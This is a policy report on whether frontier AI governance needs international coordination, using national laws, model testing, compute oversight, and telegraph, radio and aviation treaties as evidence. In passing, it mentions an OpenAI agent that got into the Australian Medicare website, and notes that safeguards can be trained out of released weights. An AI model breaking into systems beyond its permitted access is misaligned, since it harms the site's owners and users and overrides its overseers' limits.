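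All five of these activities can continue without a foreign counterpart, so they fail the first of the four questions. Developers can train, test and secure models on their own initiative. Only a government can require a licence or set liability, but it can do so without other governments. There is also no international agreement for another country to break. If companies break national law, national regulators and courts deal with it.

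### Laws that governments passed alone

| Law | What it requires of frontier developers | Start |
|---|---|---|
| China, interim measures on generative AI | Pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before offering many public services | August 2023 |
| EU, AI Act | Evaluate the most capable models, reduce their systemic risks and secure them against theft | August 2025 |
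| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, including how the company secures unreleased weights, and a report on each new model | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | January 2027 |

Legislators in these places acted without waiting for one another. The New York law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. South Korea has also passed a law with duties for "high-impact" systems in critical sectors, according to the *International AI Safety Report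 2026*.

The main threat to the American state laws has come from the federal government. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

One country's law can also bind companies in another. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand access to such a model and test it. China's regulator can have a foreign service blocked for breaking Chinese rules. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* argues that a well-designed British law could shape conduct abroad even without regulating foreign companies directly, because other governments might copy it and companies might apply one standard everywhere. The paper also warns Britain against trying to assert too much power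 outside its borders.

A country needs skills as well as legal power to regulate AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the China-based World Internet Conference, assessed the readiness of 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical testing and checking compliance. Fewer than 30 per cent had stable arrangements for controlling how developers deploy risky systems. A country without qualified testers can pass a licensing law, but its regulator may have to rely on what the developer reports.

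### Where coordination would be beneficial

Even where a country can act alone, joint action may work better. *What should be internationalised in AI governance?* (Dennis and colleagues, 2024) examined this for nine policy areas in the governance of data, compute and models. It weighed each area against the four factors introduced earlier: cross-border harm, uneven capacity to govern, incompatible standards and regulatory arbitrage (moving an activity to a country with weaker rules).

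The study found strong benefits in five areas and "lower or mixed" benefits in the other four. It did not assess functional need, which leads to different conclusions for most of the five areas with strong benefits.

| Policy area | Benefit of internationalising it, according to Dennis and colleagues | Functional need |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-provider oversight | Strong | No |
| Content provenance | Strong | Partly, since foreign software must be able to read the labels |
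| Model evaluations | Strong | No |
| Incident monitoring | Strong | Only for urgent warnings between governments |
| Risk management protocols | Strong | No |
| Data privacy | Lower or mixed | No |
| Data provenance | Lower or mixed | No |
| Chip distribution | Lower or mixed | No, although making the chips does need several countries |
| Bias mitigation | Lower or mixed | No |

Content provenance means showing where a picture, recording or text came from. An AI company might attach a hidden label to every image its model makes. If a website abroad can't read the label, its users won't learn that the image is artificial. Of the areas with a strong case for international coordination, this is the only one in which incompatible systems are a large part of the problem.

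#### Compute-provider oversight

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, so these companies are well placed to notice a large training run. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommended that the US government and industry set up a scheme, similar to the identity checks at banks, that would apply above a threshold of total computing operations. Cloud companies already count chip-hours for billing and can convert them into operations.

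One of the Texan company's accelerators performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. If a customer rents all that time from one American cloud company, that company can easily see that the run has reached the threshold and report it, so the United States doesn't need another country's help to learn of the run.

Suppose the customer rents half the chip-hours in the United States and half in Brazil. Each cloud company sees a run of about half the threshold, and neither reports it. American and Brazilian regulators would have to compare records to discover that the two halves are one run. The customer could also rent everything in a country with no scheme. An American scheme works without foreign partners, but it has a gap that only they can close. That gap is a good reason to coordinate, and it explains how an area can rank highly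 in the study without any functional need.

Brazil, on the other side of the gap, may be less willing to close it. Doing so would make Brazil safer, but its data centres might lose customers who wanted to avoid scrutiny.

#### Model evaluations

Countries can also test models alone, but a dangerous model can harm people in several countries, few places have enough skilled testers, and separate tests duplicate work. *Position* (2026) points out that without harmonised technical standards, one country may class a system as low risk and another as high risk, and companies have to repeat assessments. If ten countries each require their own $2 million evaluation, a developer pays $20 million for what may be largely the same information. A large company can afford this more easily than a start-up. *Position* proposes keeping national laws but adding a shared, machine-readable way of describing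 risk.

*Position* warns that shared standards may also entrench the biggest companies and shut out those with little capacity to comply, especially from poorer countries, unless the standards are open and cheap to follow.

#### The costs of a common rule

The Centre for Future Generations, which co-published *What should be internationalised in AI governance?*, concludes in its summary of the paper that the four areas with a weaker case for international coordination should stay national or be less internationalised. This makes sense because coordination has drawbacks even where the case for it is strong, including the constraints on sovereignty, long negotiations and reduced room for experiments listed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

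The loss of experiments seems especially important now. The safety report says it is too early to assess in detail how the new laws will affect companies' practices or actual risks. If thirty governments had first negotiated a common law, Illinois might not have been free to try compulsory audits. Other places can now see whether the audits find anything and copy them if they do. A treaty signed today would probably commit countries to a design that nobody has tested for long. The danger of waiting is that a model could cause a disaster before the experiments produce results.

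### Testing together, and testing with permission

#### Making results comparable

Two institutes can test the same model competently and get very different results. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of breaking into a practice network on each attempt. It will succeed 20 per cent of the time if a British institute gives it one attempt, but 89 per cent of the time if a Japanese institute gives it ten independent attempts and counts any success (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A law restricting models with success rates above 50 per cent would therefore apply to this model in Japan but not in Britain.

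The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science works on this problem. Nine countries and the EU launched it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and it took its present name in December 2025. The founders included the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore, but not China. In its first joint exercise, American, British and Singaporean testers all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 for academic knowledge, false statements and performance in several languages.

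Agreeing on the number of attempts is close to a coordination problem, like choosing a common form for incident reports. The incentives change under mutual recognition, where governments accept each other's certificates. A country whose companies wanted to sell abroad could then gain by testing their models leniently, since a pass at home would open the other countries' markets. Countries can adopt comparable methods without enforcement, but mutual recognition needs some way to check that the testers are honest.

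*International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* envisages a system in which evaluators and regulators give one another safety assurances. The World Internet Conference likewise wants countries to coordinate evaluations to produce comparable evidence that others can review. The Chinese and Western experts behind that proposal agree more closely on testing methods than their governments do on rules.

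#### Testing that depends on consent

Meta had released Llama's weights, so the testers in the first exercise could download the model. A foreign government that wants to test an unreleased model usually has to ask the developer for access. In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. The British institute had no power under British law to demand either model.

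A developer may agree to government testing because it gets expert testing and can tell customers that a government has examined its model. But it can decide how long the testers have, whether they see the model without safeguards, and what they may publish. It is most likely to refuse when it expects a bad result or when a rival is about to release first, and those are the cases where an outside test would be most useful.

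The developer's own government can also block foreign testing. An order like the one that cut off foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 would stop British testers even if the company wanted their help, unless the US Commerce Department made an exception. A foreign institute therefore needs cooperation from the developer's country to test a model before release, but that country can test the model without the institute, so the institute has little to bargain with.

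The EU has a stronger position because it controls access to its market. The AI Office can insist on testing a company's model if the company wants to sell in the EU, but it has much less power over companies that don't sell there.

### Why national rules may fail to protect

All of these laws can work as written and still leave people in danger, because a government controls only its own developers and the harm can come from developers in other countries.

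#### Races between developers

A country that regulates alone may slow its own companies and change little else. Suppose a new rule adds three months of testing before release, and the nearest foreign competitor is two months behind. The competitor would release first, with whatever safeguards it chose. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes how institutions may favour stronger safeguards but fear losing an advantage to others that move faster. A legislature that expects its companies to lose their lead may weaken the rule before passing it.

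Companies have also planned for competitors that take fewer precautions. OpenAI's safety framework, as summarised in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, requires the company to halt development of a model that reaches its "critical" level until it has specified safeguards. The April 2025 version also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had really changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. It is reasonable for a company not to hold back when doing so would achieve nothing, but this provision means that one less careful competitor could lead OpenAI to relax its own requirements.

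#### Regulatory arbitrage

Moving abroad helps a developer avoid rules on training and internal use much more than rules on sales. If a French company moves its headquarters to Dubai but keeps selling in Paris, the AI Act still applies to the models it sells there. If it moves its training runs to Dubai, France has little power over them. It can also use a model internally in Dubai without putting it on any market. Internal use is a serious gap, because the OpenAI agent that got into the Australian Medicare website was also running internally.

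*AI regulation*, a paper on competition between regulators, describes four possible results of this contest:

- separate local regimes
- international harmonisation
- one power imposing its rules on others, often called the "Brussels effect" after the EU's influence
- fragmentation into incompatible national internets

Current laws look mostly like separate local regimes, with some European influence abroad. Harmonisation would do most to stop companies from choosing countries for their weak rules, but the countries that attract companies this way have the least reason to join.

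#### Openly released weights

If a developer publishes a model's weights, people anywhere can download and run them or train the model further to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds fundamental limits to how thoroughly anyone can safeguard such models. A licensing law in France might stop a French company from releasing a dangerous model, but a criminal in France could still download a similar one released abroad. If that model comes out six months after the French one would have, the law only delays access by six months, though that could be enough time to fix some vulnerable software.

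Theft has a similar effect. Suppose five countries each have one developer with an equally dangerous model, and each developer has an independent 5 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. The chance that at least one model is stolen that year is about 23 per cent. If one country makes theft from its developer impossible, the chance falls only to about 19 per cent.

National law is still useful despite these limits. American companies build many of the strongest models, so a strict American law alone would cover much of frontier development. A country that tests models also catches faults that would have harmed its own people. A small country's law has less effect on global danger, even if it is well written.

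### Restraint that no technology forces on states

The leading countries would have to limit themselves together to reduce the danger from a race. They might agree not to train models above a certain capability until the developers pass safety tests, or not to release the weights of models that can help make biological weapons. They would face a problem like the prisoner's dilemma, because each country could gain by secretly going ahead while the others wait.

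A country that breaks the limit suffers no automatic penalty. Its chips keep working, it can still train models, and its AI agents can still trade with foreign ones. The technology therefore does not require states to coordinate in the way that may matter most for safety.

Governments would have to supply the missing enforcement. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) observes that many existing initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles. It proposes a treaty that would set a compute threshold, require model and security audits above it, and let an international network of AI safety institutes pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Granting the power to pause would be a much larger concession than sharing test methods, and a government that believed it was ahead would give up the most.

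Members would also need to know whether others were complying. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) considers what an internationally accepted method might confirm about a developer, such as its test results, safety measures and compute use, without exposing company secrets. It argues that such a method could reduce geopolitical tension. But confirming a developer's claims about one data centre doesn't show that it has no others, so inspectors verifying a limit on training would also need some way to find undeclared runs.

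### What the two leading powers want

The American and Chinese presidents both gave their views on global AI rules in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Trump told leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) countries that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" that would control and stifle AI, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). He called the technology "almost completely good" but said that people had to manage its bad elements very carefully.

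It is uncertain whether Trump rejected robust regulation or "globalist" regulation. Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), a Turkish news report, uses "globalist". The difference matters because opposition to robust regulation would extend to strict American laws, while opposition to globalist regulation would leave Washington free to pass its own. On either reading, the United States rejected binding international limits.

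Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that China and the United States should coordinate to guard against safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi had called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes.

China's foreign ministry recorded Trump calling for cooperation on AI, though its account named no mechanism. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told the American broadcaster NBC that he and China's leader both thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition". Without a definition, the guardrails don't require either country to stop anything.

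China may also be giving up less by taking this position than it appears to. Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips than American companies, partly because of American export controls, so a shared limit on the size of training runs would probably restrict American companies first. Shared technical standards could also help Chinese companies sell abroad. Xi may still be sincerely concerned about safety, but a specific Chinese offer to limit China's own developers would be better evidence of that than a general call for coordination.

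In AsiaOne's report, Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, the most concrete restraint to come out of Shenzhen. Each country can keep that promise without the other's help, but neither has an obvious way to check whether the other's officers really consider a decision or just approve what a machine recommends.

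## Radio and telegraph: from connecting messages to answering distress calls

In 1852, France and the Grand Duchy of Baden shared a telegraph office in Strasbourg, staffed by one clerk from each side. When a telegram came from Paris for Baden, the French clerk wrote it on a form and handed it across the table to the other clerk, who translated it into German and sent it on, as ITU's *Pre-1865 International Telegraph Agreements* describes.

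### What the telegraph convention standardised

Telegrams stopped at borders because each country had built its own network, with its own equipment and operating rules. Two countries that agreed to connect still had to decide whose messages went first. At Oderberg, on the line between Berlin and Vienna, Austrian telegrams had priority on even dates and Prussian ones on odd dates.

Groups of neighbouring countries solved much of this before 1865. In 1851, a union of German-speaking states decided to connect its members' lines and use Morse equipment on them. France, Belgium and others formed a western European union in 1855. Messages could then cross some borders without a clerk, but a long-distance telegram might fall under three different conventions.

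Twenty European states replaced these arrangements with the International Telegraph Convention, signed in Paris in May 1865. Only 11 of its 63 articles were new, according to ITU's *Paris, 1865* (2015), so governments were mostly extending rules they had already tried. Britain was not invited, because private companies ran its telegraphs.

The text, in ITU's *Convention télégraphique internationale de Paris (1865) et Règlement de service international (1865)*, covers most of what two networks need to agree on:

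- **Equipment:** International lines would use Morse apparatus for the time being.
- **Order:** Government telegrams went first, then messages about running the service, then private ones.
- **Price:** Every telegram sent by the same route between two countries cost the same, with at most two price zones in a large country. The basic charge covered twenty words, and each further ten words, or part of ten, added half. If twenty words cost 4 francs, thirty-five cost 8.
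- **Access:** Anyone could send an international telegram, and governments promised to keep it secret.

The members left each government to decide which messages to allow. A government could stop a private telegram that it considered dangerous to the state or contrary to its laws, public order or morals. It could also suspend its entire international service if it told the other members. Russia, Switzerland and the Ottoman Empire could all sign because none of them had to accept another's idea of a dangerous message.

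### Marconi's refusal to connect

Radio signals crossed borders without a clerk or a wire, but Guglielmo Marconi's company soon created a new barrier. It supplied ships with both radio sets and operators, and it told the operators not to exchange messages with anyone using a competitor's equipment, except in emergencies.

Suppose Marconi has 80 of the 100 coast stations on a route and a competitor has the other 20. If the two networks refuse to connect, a shipowner can reach only the stations of the network he chooses. If they connect, customers of both can reach all 100. Marconi's customers gain 20 stations, but the competitor's gain 80, and Marconi loses its main selling point. A dominant network may therefore prefer not to connect with its rivals, and the same problem could arise with AI agent protocols.

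Germany, which had a radio industry of its own, invited other governments to Berlin in 1903. Seven delegations proposed that coast stations accept messages from ships regardless of their equipment and give priority to calls for help. Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963) reprints their proposal along with British and Italian reservations. Italy had promised Marconi that it would keep the details of his installations secret, so it could not agree to publish them.

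At a second Berlin conference, in 1906, 27 countries signed a convention that required ships and coast stations to exchange messages regardless of the equipment they used. A government could exempt some coast stations if it opened others nearby that served everyone. Tower (1906), the American ambassador, explained in *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State* that Britain needed this exception because of its contracts with Marconi. The US Navy was already using eight different systems together, which undercut the argument that rival systems could not communicate.

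Messages between ships caused a bigger fight. According to Tower, Britain's chief delegate told the Americans that his side would "fight us tooth and nail". Britain then offered to accept messages about saving life and property, and Germany suggested adding messages about navigation. The Americans insisted on all messages and won the vote. To keep Britain in the main convention, the conference put the rule in a separate agreement, which 21 countries signed but Britain, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Persia and Portugal did not.

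The British offer shows that help for ships in trouble was easy to agree on. Marconi made an exception for emergencies anyway, and the company could answer them without losing its commercial advantage. Compulsory connection probably mattered more for warnings about ice or wrecks, which an operator might not treat as emergencies.

### A common call for help

The 1906 rules, printed in the U.S. Navy Department's *International Wireless Telegraph Convention* (1907), gave ships in distress a single signal of three dots, three dashes and three dots, now known as SOS. A station that heard it had to stop all other traffic until the emergency exchange was over. If the ship called a particular station, that station had to answer; otherwise, every station that heard the call had to answer.

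Governments successfully coordinated on a common distress signal. The crew of a sinking ship needs others to understand its call, so it has no reason to invent its own signal. Other stations are delayed only briefly when they give the call priority, and their own ships may need the same priority one day. Governments even applied the priority rule to their naval and military stations, which they exempted from almost everything else in the convention.

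Governments could also punish offenders. Each government licensed the radio stations on its own ships and certified their operators, and it could withdraw a license or certificate. If a ship kept breaking the rules and its government did nothing, another country could tell its coast stations to refuse the ship's messages.

This was piggybacking, since a ship had to follow the rules to keep its access to the network. But the duty to answer distress calls had no exception for ships that broke the rules, so coast stations presumably still had to help if one was sinking. The convention also did not require ships to carry radios, and a ship without one had no access to lose.

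### What failed on the night of the Titanic

The Titanic hit an iceberg at 11:40 p.m. on 14 April 1912. About 35 minutes later, its two radio operators, who worked for Marconi, began sending distress calls, using both SOS and the company's older signal, CQD.

Another ship, the Californian, had stopped for the night because of ice. Most estimates put it between 8 and 20 miles away. It had a Marconi radio, but its only operator had gone to bed shortly before the collision. Officers on deck saw rockets but did not wake him until morning.

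The Carpathia was much further away, about 58 miles. It also had only one operator, who happened to still be listening. The ship reached the lifeboats at about 4 a.m. and rescued some 700 people, but about 1,500 had died.

Nobody knows how many people the Californian could have saved. At 11 knots in clear water, it would have taken 45 to 110 minutes to arrive. The Titanic stayed afloat for about two hours after its first distress call, but ice would have slowed the Californian.

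All three ships had Marconi sets, and the Californian's operator would have understood either signal, so incompatible equipment was not the problem. The system could work well when people were awake. After a collision off Nantucket in January 1909, radio calls from the liner Republic brought help because somebody was listening, and about 1,500 people survived.

If three ships are in range and each has an even chance of having an operator on duty, nobody hears the distress call one time in eight. Keeping watch is a cooperation problem because a shipowner who hires a second operator to improve those odds pays the wages, while the benefit goes mostly to people on other ships.

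### Making ships carry radios and listen

The United States had already started using its control of ports to require radios on ships. A 1910 law barred passenger steamers, foreign or American, with fifty or more people on board from leaving an American port on a long voyage without a working radio and a skilled operator. The company that installed the radio had to agree to exchange messages with other systems. In July 1912, Congress also required a constant watch and at least two operators.

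These rules also depended on access, but to ports rather than the radio network. A shipping line could avoid them only by giving up its American business, which a transatlantic line could hardly afford. A single large port state could therefore impose a safety rule on foreign ships without a treaty, but only on those that used its ports.

The next radio conference met in London in June 1912. Its convention, published in His Majesty's Stationery Office's *International Radiotelegraph Convention* (1913), moved the duty to exchange messages between ships into the main text, and this time Britain signed. According to Wikipedia's *International Radiotelegraph Convention (1912)*, Marconi had given up its policy of refusal by then, and the new rules required certain ships to keep a continuous watch and others to listen for the first ten minutes of every hour. The treaty's rules applied only to ships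 that had a radio.

Governments dealt with the remaining ships in a separate treaty, the Convention on the Safety of Life at Sea, signed in London in January 1914. Lord Mersey, who had led the British inquiry into the Titanic, chaired the conference. The Spectator (1914) wrote admiringly that countries had reached almost unanimous agreement on such a technical subject in two months. The convention required radios on ocean-going ships with fifty or more people on board, subject to the exemptions mentioned by a British minister (Hansard, 1914). Many of these ships also had to keep a continuous radio watch.

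Enforcement began with the flag state, the country where a ship is registered. Marine Review (1914) reported that governments promised to pass the regulations the convention needed. They also had to have each ship surveyed before it entered service and, according to Marine Review, once a year after that. A ship that passed received a certificate. Officials in a foreign port could check that the certificate was valid and that the ship broadly matched it, without repeating the whole survey. Countries therefore accepted each other's certificates, and the port checks guarded against dishonest or careless inspectors.

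The First World War kept the 1914 convention from coming into force, so for years these duties depended on national laws. Governments agreed on a successor in 1929, and Britain put it into domestic law through the *Merchant Shipping (Safety And Load Line Conventions) Act 1932*, which covers radio and lifesaving equipment.

Machines that rang a bell when they detected a distress signal later made it cheaper to keep watch. The signal had to be distinct from ordinary Morse, so a 1927 radio conference chose twelve four-second dashes with one-second gaps, which took about a minute to send. Some ships could then meet their duty to listen with fewer operators. Later radio conferences also supported other safety systems, for example by setting aside frequencies for tracking aircraft.

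| Safety measure | Main rules | Would it hold without enforcement? |
|---|---|---|
| A common distress signal | 1906 radio convention | Yes, since a ship in trouble wants others to understand it |
| Priority for distress calls | 1906 radio convention | Mostly, since it costs little and any ship may need it |
| Exchange of messages between rival systems | 1906 and 1912 radio conventions | Not while one company gains by refusing |
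| Carrying a radio | National laws and the 1914 safety convention | Only on ships where it pays for itself |
| Keeping a continuous watch | National laws, the 1912 radio rules and the 1914 safety convention | No, since the benefit goes mostly to other ships |

Interconnection made distress calls understandable and gave them priority. Both gains were substantial and cost little once governments had agreed to connect their systems. Making sure somebody heard the calls was more expensive, and it required laws that officials could enforce by inspecting ships or keeping them in port.

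### The split in Dubai

In December 2012, members of the International Telecommunication Union, the successor to the telegraph union of 1865, met in Dubai to revise a 1988 treaty on international telecommunications. Much of the agenda was technical or commercial. Pepper and Sharp, who worked for the network equipment company Cisco, list mobile roaming, telephone numbering, fraud and the internet among the topics.

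The new treaty also had short articles on network security and on unsolicited bulk messages such as spam. Russia, China and many African and Middle Eastern countries wanted more government oversight of the internet, while an American-led group wanted governments to leave it largely alone, according to BusinessTech's *Global telecom treaty signed by 89 nations* (2012). Even a rule against spam was contentious, because a government that filters spam may have to inspect messages and could use the same power to censor them.

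The American ambassador, Terry Kramer, objected to proposals to give governments control over internet names and addresses. In a statement quoted in Corwin (2012), *State Dept WCIT Briefing/ITR Signatories*, he said that only organisations that include companies and other groups as well as governments could legitimately handle these. The dispute peaked when delegates voted at short notice, during an evening session, on a resolution about the union's role in internet policy. eWeek's *WCIT Treaty Talks End in Dubai With Walkout of U.S., Allies* reports that the delegates had expected to keep the subject out.

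Eighty-nine countries signed. The number that did not is usually given as 55, which assumes that 144 were entitled to sign. But ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai with 89 countries having signed the updated International Telecommunication Regulations* (2012) reports that 151 member states attended, which would mean that 62 of them did not sign. The digital rights group Access Now cites an ITU figure of 154 eligible countries, which would raise the number to 65. Not all of these were refusals, since some delegations wanted to consult their governments first.

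The split did not interrupt telephone service. Russia signed the new treaty and the United States did not, but calls from Moscow to Chicago still went through. The two networks used the same numbering plan and compatible signalling, and their telephone companies had contracts for carrying and paying for calls, none of which depended on the new treaty. Countries that did not sign also remained bound by the 1988 version.

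The signatories could have threatened to disconnect the countries that declined to sign, but carrying out the threat would have hurt the signatories too, because those countries still dominated internet traffic (CircleID, 2012). For example, if Russia had disconnected the United States for rejecting an article on spam, Russians could no longer have called Chicago.

The security rules were therefore in the same document as the telecommunications rules, but countries could keep their connections without accepting them. A safety rule in a technical treaty has little force if a country can reject the treaty and lose nothing. The contested rules also led countries to reject parts of the treaty that they might otherwise have accepted, such as those on roaming.

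Many governments declined to sign the final text even though it had been weakened. Access Now noted that it left out proposals on how internet traffic is routed and on making senders pay, both of which had alarmed opponents. The governments that declined probably objected to the union having any role in the internet, however mild the wording. If so, a safety rule can fail because governments distrust the organisation responsible for it, even when they could accept the rule itself.

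Distress calls did not cause the same trouble. The 1988 treaty already gave them priority, and the Dubai text kept that rule. Governments that disagreed about censorship could still agree that distress calls should come first. In 1865, the members had avoided a similar fight over the content of ordinary messages by letting each government apply its own rules, but that left them without a common standard.

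## Aviation: shared frequencies, route access and safety audits

A flight from London to Singapore crosses the airspace of about a dozen countries. Its pilots talk to controllers in each of them on frequencies between 118 and 137 megahertz and navigate by the same satellite signals throughout. If India moved its controllers to a different band, an aircraft without a radio for that band could not safely enter Indian airspace. Vassiliev's *Radio spectrum coordination* reports that more than 100,000 flights a day depend on harmonised frequencies, and that harmonisation also makes the equipment simpler. The functional need is even stronger in the air than at sea, because an aircraft that loses radio contact has to land within hours, while a ship can keep sailing or stop.

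### Who makes the rules

Two United Nations agencies share responsibility for aviation's radio frequencies. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) allocates bands of radio spectrum to aviation, mobile phones, satellites and other uses. Governments revise these allocations every few years at a World Radiocommunication Conference. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) writes standards for the equipment and procedures used in aviation's bands. Its standards also cover many other parts of aviation, such as pilot licences and aircraft maintenance.

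ICAO works under the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which 52 countries signed in Chicago in December 1944. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of lessons for AI, notes that formal treaties were more likely to gain support then than now.

The Chicago Convention piggybacks safety standards on international flights, which are the host arrangement. Each country controls its own airspace, so an airline needs permission to run a scheduled service there. But if Kenya certifies an airliner as airworthy under rules that meet ICAO's minimum standards, France has to accept the certificate when the aircraft lands in Paris. If Kenya's rules fall below those standards, other countries can stop accepting its certificates.

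The standards are in 19 annexes, which ICAO's 36-member Council can adopt by a two-thirds vote. A country that does not follow a standard must tell ICAO how its own rules differ. ICAO cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft, so enforcement currently depends mostly on the countries that control airspace and airports. In *Enhancing the Enforcement Powers of ICAO in Aviation Safety and Security*, Aquilina (2024) looks for changes that would help ICAO enforce compliance.

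### Tracking aircraft after MH370

On 8 March 2014, Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 disappeared on its way from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing with 239 people on board. Searchers scanned about 120,000 square kilometres of seabed over the next three years without finding the wreck.

Many airliners already broadcast their identity and position automatically at 1,090 megahertz, but ground stations can receive the signal only within line of sight, which excludes most of the ocean. Satellites could receive the same broadcasts if governments allocated the band for that use. Governments did so in Geneva on 11 November 2015, 20 months after Flight MH370 disappeared. ITU's *Radio spectrum allocated for global flight tracking* (2015) gives the band as 1,087.7 to 1,092.3 megahertz.

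This was an easy agreement because nobody had to give up much. Aircraft could keep their transmitters, and ITU's treaty text bars the new satellite service from claiming protection against the aviation navigation stations that share the band. According to ITU, a related resolution left ICAO to set the satellites' performance requirements. Mobile phone companies had a harder time at the same conference. According to ICAO, they wanted up to 1,200 megahertz of extra spectrum in a range that included several aviation bands, so giving them spectrum there could have left aviation worse off.

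ICAO adopted a tracking standard the same month, and it took effect for airlines in November 2018 (Marin, 2016, *Aircraft Tracking GADSS Update*). Airlines must track large aircraft over oceans automatically at least every 15 minutes, unless air traffic controllers already receive their positions that often. According to ICAO's *The Global Aeronautical Distress and Safety System (GADSS)*, this duty applies only to aircraft that weigh more than 45.5 tonnes at take-off and have more than 19 seats. For other flights by aircraft over 27 tonnes, 15-minute tracking is only a recommendation. Airlines can use any suitable technology, so the new satellite band made tracking easier but was not required.

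An airliner flying at 900 kilometres an hour travels 225 kilometres in 15 minutes. If it vanishes just before its next 15-minute report, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 160,000 square kilometres, which is larger than Greece. Regular tracking might not have found MH370, because its transponder, which broadcasts the plane's position, stopped working about 40 minutes after take-off. But a missed report would at least have raised the alarm sooner.

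ICAO therefore added a stricter rule for aircraft in distress. According to its *Understanding GADSS*, the tracking equipment must turn itself on in flight, send a position at least once a minute and keep working if the aircraft loses electrical power. The aim is to locate a crash to within six nautical miles, which would cut the search area to about 390 square kilometres.

Aviation Week's *ICAO Postpones Distress Tracking Mandate* reports that ICAO first planned to require distress tracking from 2021 but postponed it to 2023 because the industry was not ready. ICAO later moved the date to January 2025. The requirement applies only to aircraft over 27 tonnes that receive their first airworthiness certificate from 2024 onwards. Airliners often fly for 25 years, so many without the equipment will still be in service in the 2040s. According to ICAO, distress signals have gone into a shared database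 since November 2025, and the database alerts airlines, controllers and rescue teams.

Somebody has to check that airlines track their aircraft because, as with the radio watch on ships, much of the benefit goes to people other than the company that pays. In 2018, the European programme that inspects foreign aircraft at airports told OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and flight operators, that it had no plans to check the 15-minute rule. This left enforcement largely to each airline's home regulator.

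### Altimeters, jamming and the limits of an allocation

A radio altimeter measures an aircraft's height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. Pilots and automatic systems rely on it when landing in fog. Altimeters use the band from 4.2 to 4.4 gigahertz worldwide. In early 2021, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which manages civilian spectrum, sold phone companies the right to use 3.7 to 3.98 gigahertz for 5G in an auction that raised about $81 billion.

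The phone signals and the altimeters were therefore 220 megahertz apart, and both stayed within their own bands. But many altimeters dated from a time when nearby frequencies carried faint satellite signals, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) feared that strong 5G signals would disrupt their readings. The FCC considered the gap wide enough, and the two agencies were still arguing as the launch approached. According to a notice carried by ARSA (2022), a trade group for aircraft repair stations, phone companies could start in 46 markets on 5 December 2021, but the FAA did not expect them to do so until 5 January.

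AT&T and Verizon then waited until 19 January and held back some transmitters near airports. Several foreign airlines still cancelled flights to the United States that week. Over the next two years, airlines fitted filters or replaced their altimeters. The international allocation could not settle the dispute because it covered only who could transmit where. It did not specify how well altimeters had to reject signals from neighbouring frequencies, or whether phone companies or airlines should pay for the solution.

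Jamming of satellite navigation is a more serious problem because it is deliberate. Signals from GPS satellites travel about 20,000 kilometres and arrive very weak. If a jammer 200 kilometres away radiates the same power towards the aircraft, its signal arrives about 10,000 times stronger. Spoofing, or sending false navigation signals, can make an aircraft calculate the wrong position. In April 2024, interference forced two Finnair flights to Tartu in Estonia to turn back. The airline suspended the route for a month while the airport introduced a way to land without GPS.

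Estonia and its neighbours blame Russia for much of the interference in the region. According to Vassiliev, the ITU collects technical reports and brings the affected governments together, and a 2023 resolution urges countries to protect these frequencies. These measures cannot force anyone to switch off a transmitter. The ITU's constitution also leaves countries free to run military radios as they wish, requiring them to prevent harmful interference only "so far as possible".

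A government that jams signals to confuse enemy drones gets a military benefit, while much of the harm falls on foreign airlines and their passengers. Threatening to exclude it from a network has little effect, because jamming doesn't require anyone's permission or cooperation. The EU had already carried out its most obvious threat by closing its airspace to Russian airlines in February 2022.

### Auditing governments

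ICAO began auditing its members' safety oversight in 1999, after a rise in accidents during the late 1980s and 1990s. The auditors assess governments rather than airlines. They check, for example, whether a country has an adequate aviation law, enough qualified inspectors and a way to make sure airlines fix faults.

ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* defines a country's score as the share of applicable audit questions for which its performance is satisfactory. The list used from 2022 to 2024 had 790 questions. By January 2025, ICAO had carried out audit activities in 187 of its 193 members. ICAO says those 187 countries oversee 99 per cent of international air traffic.

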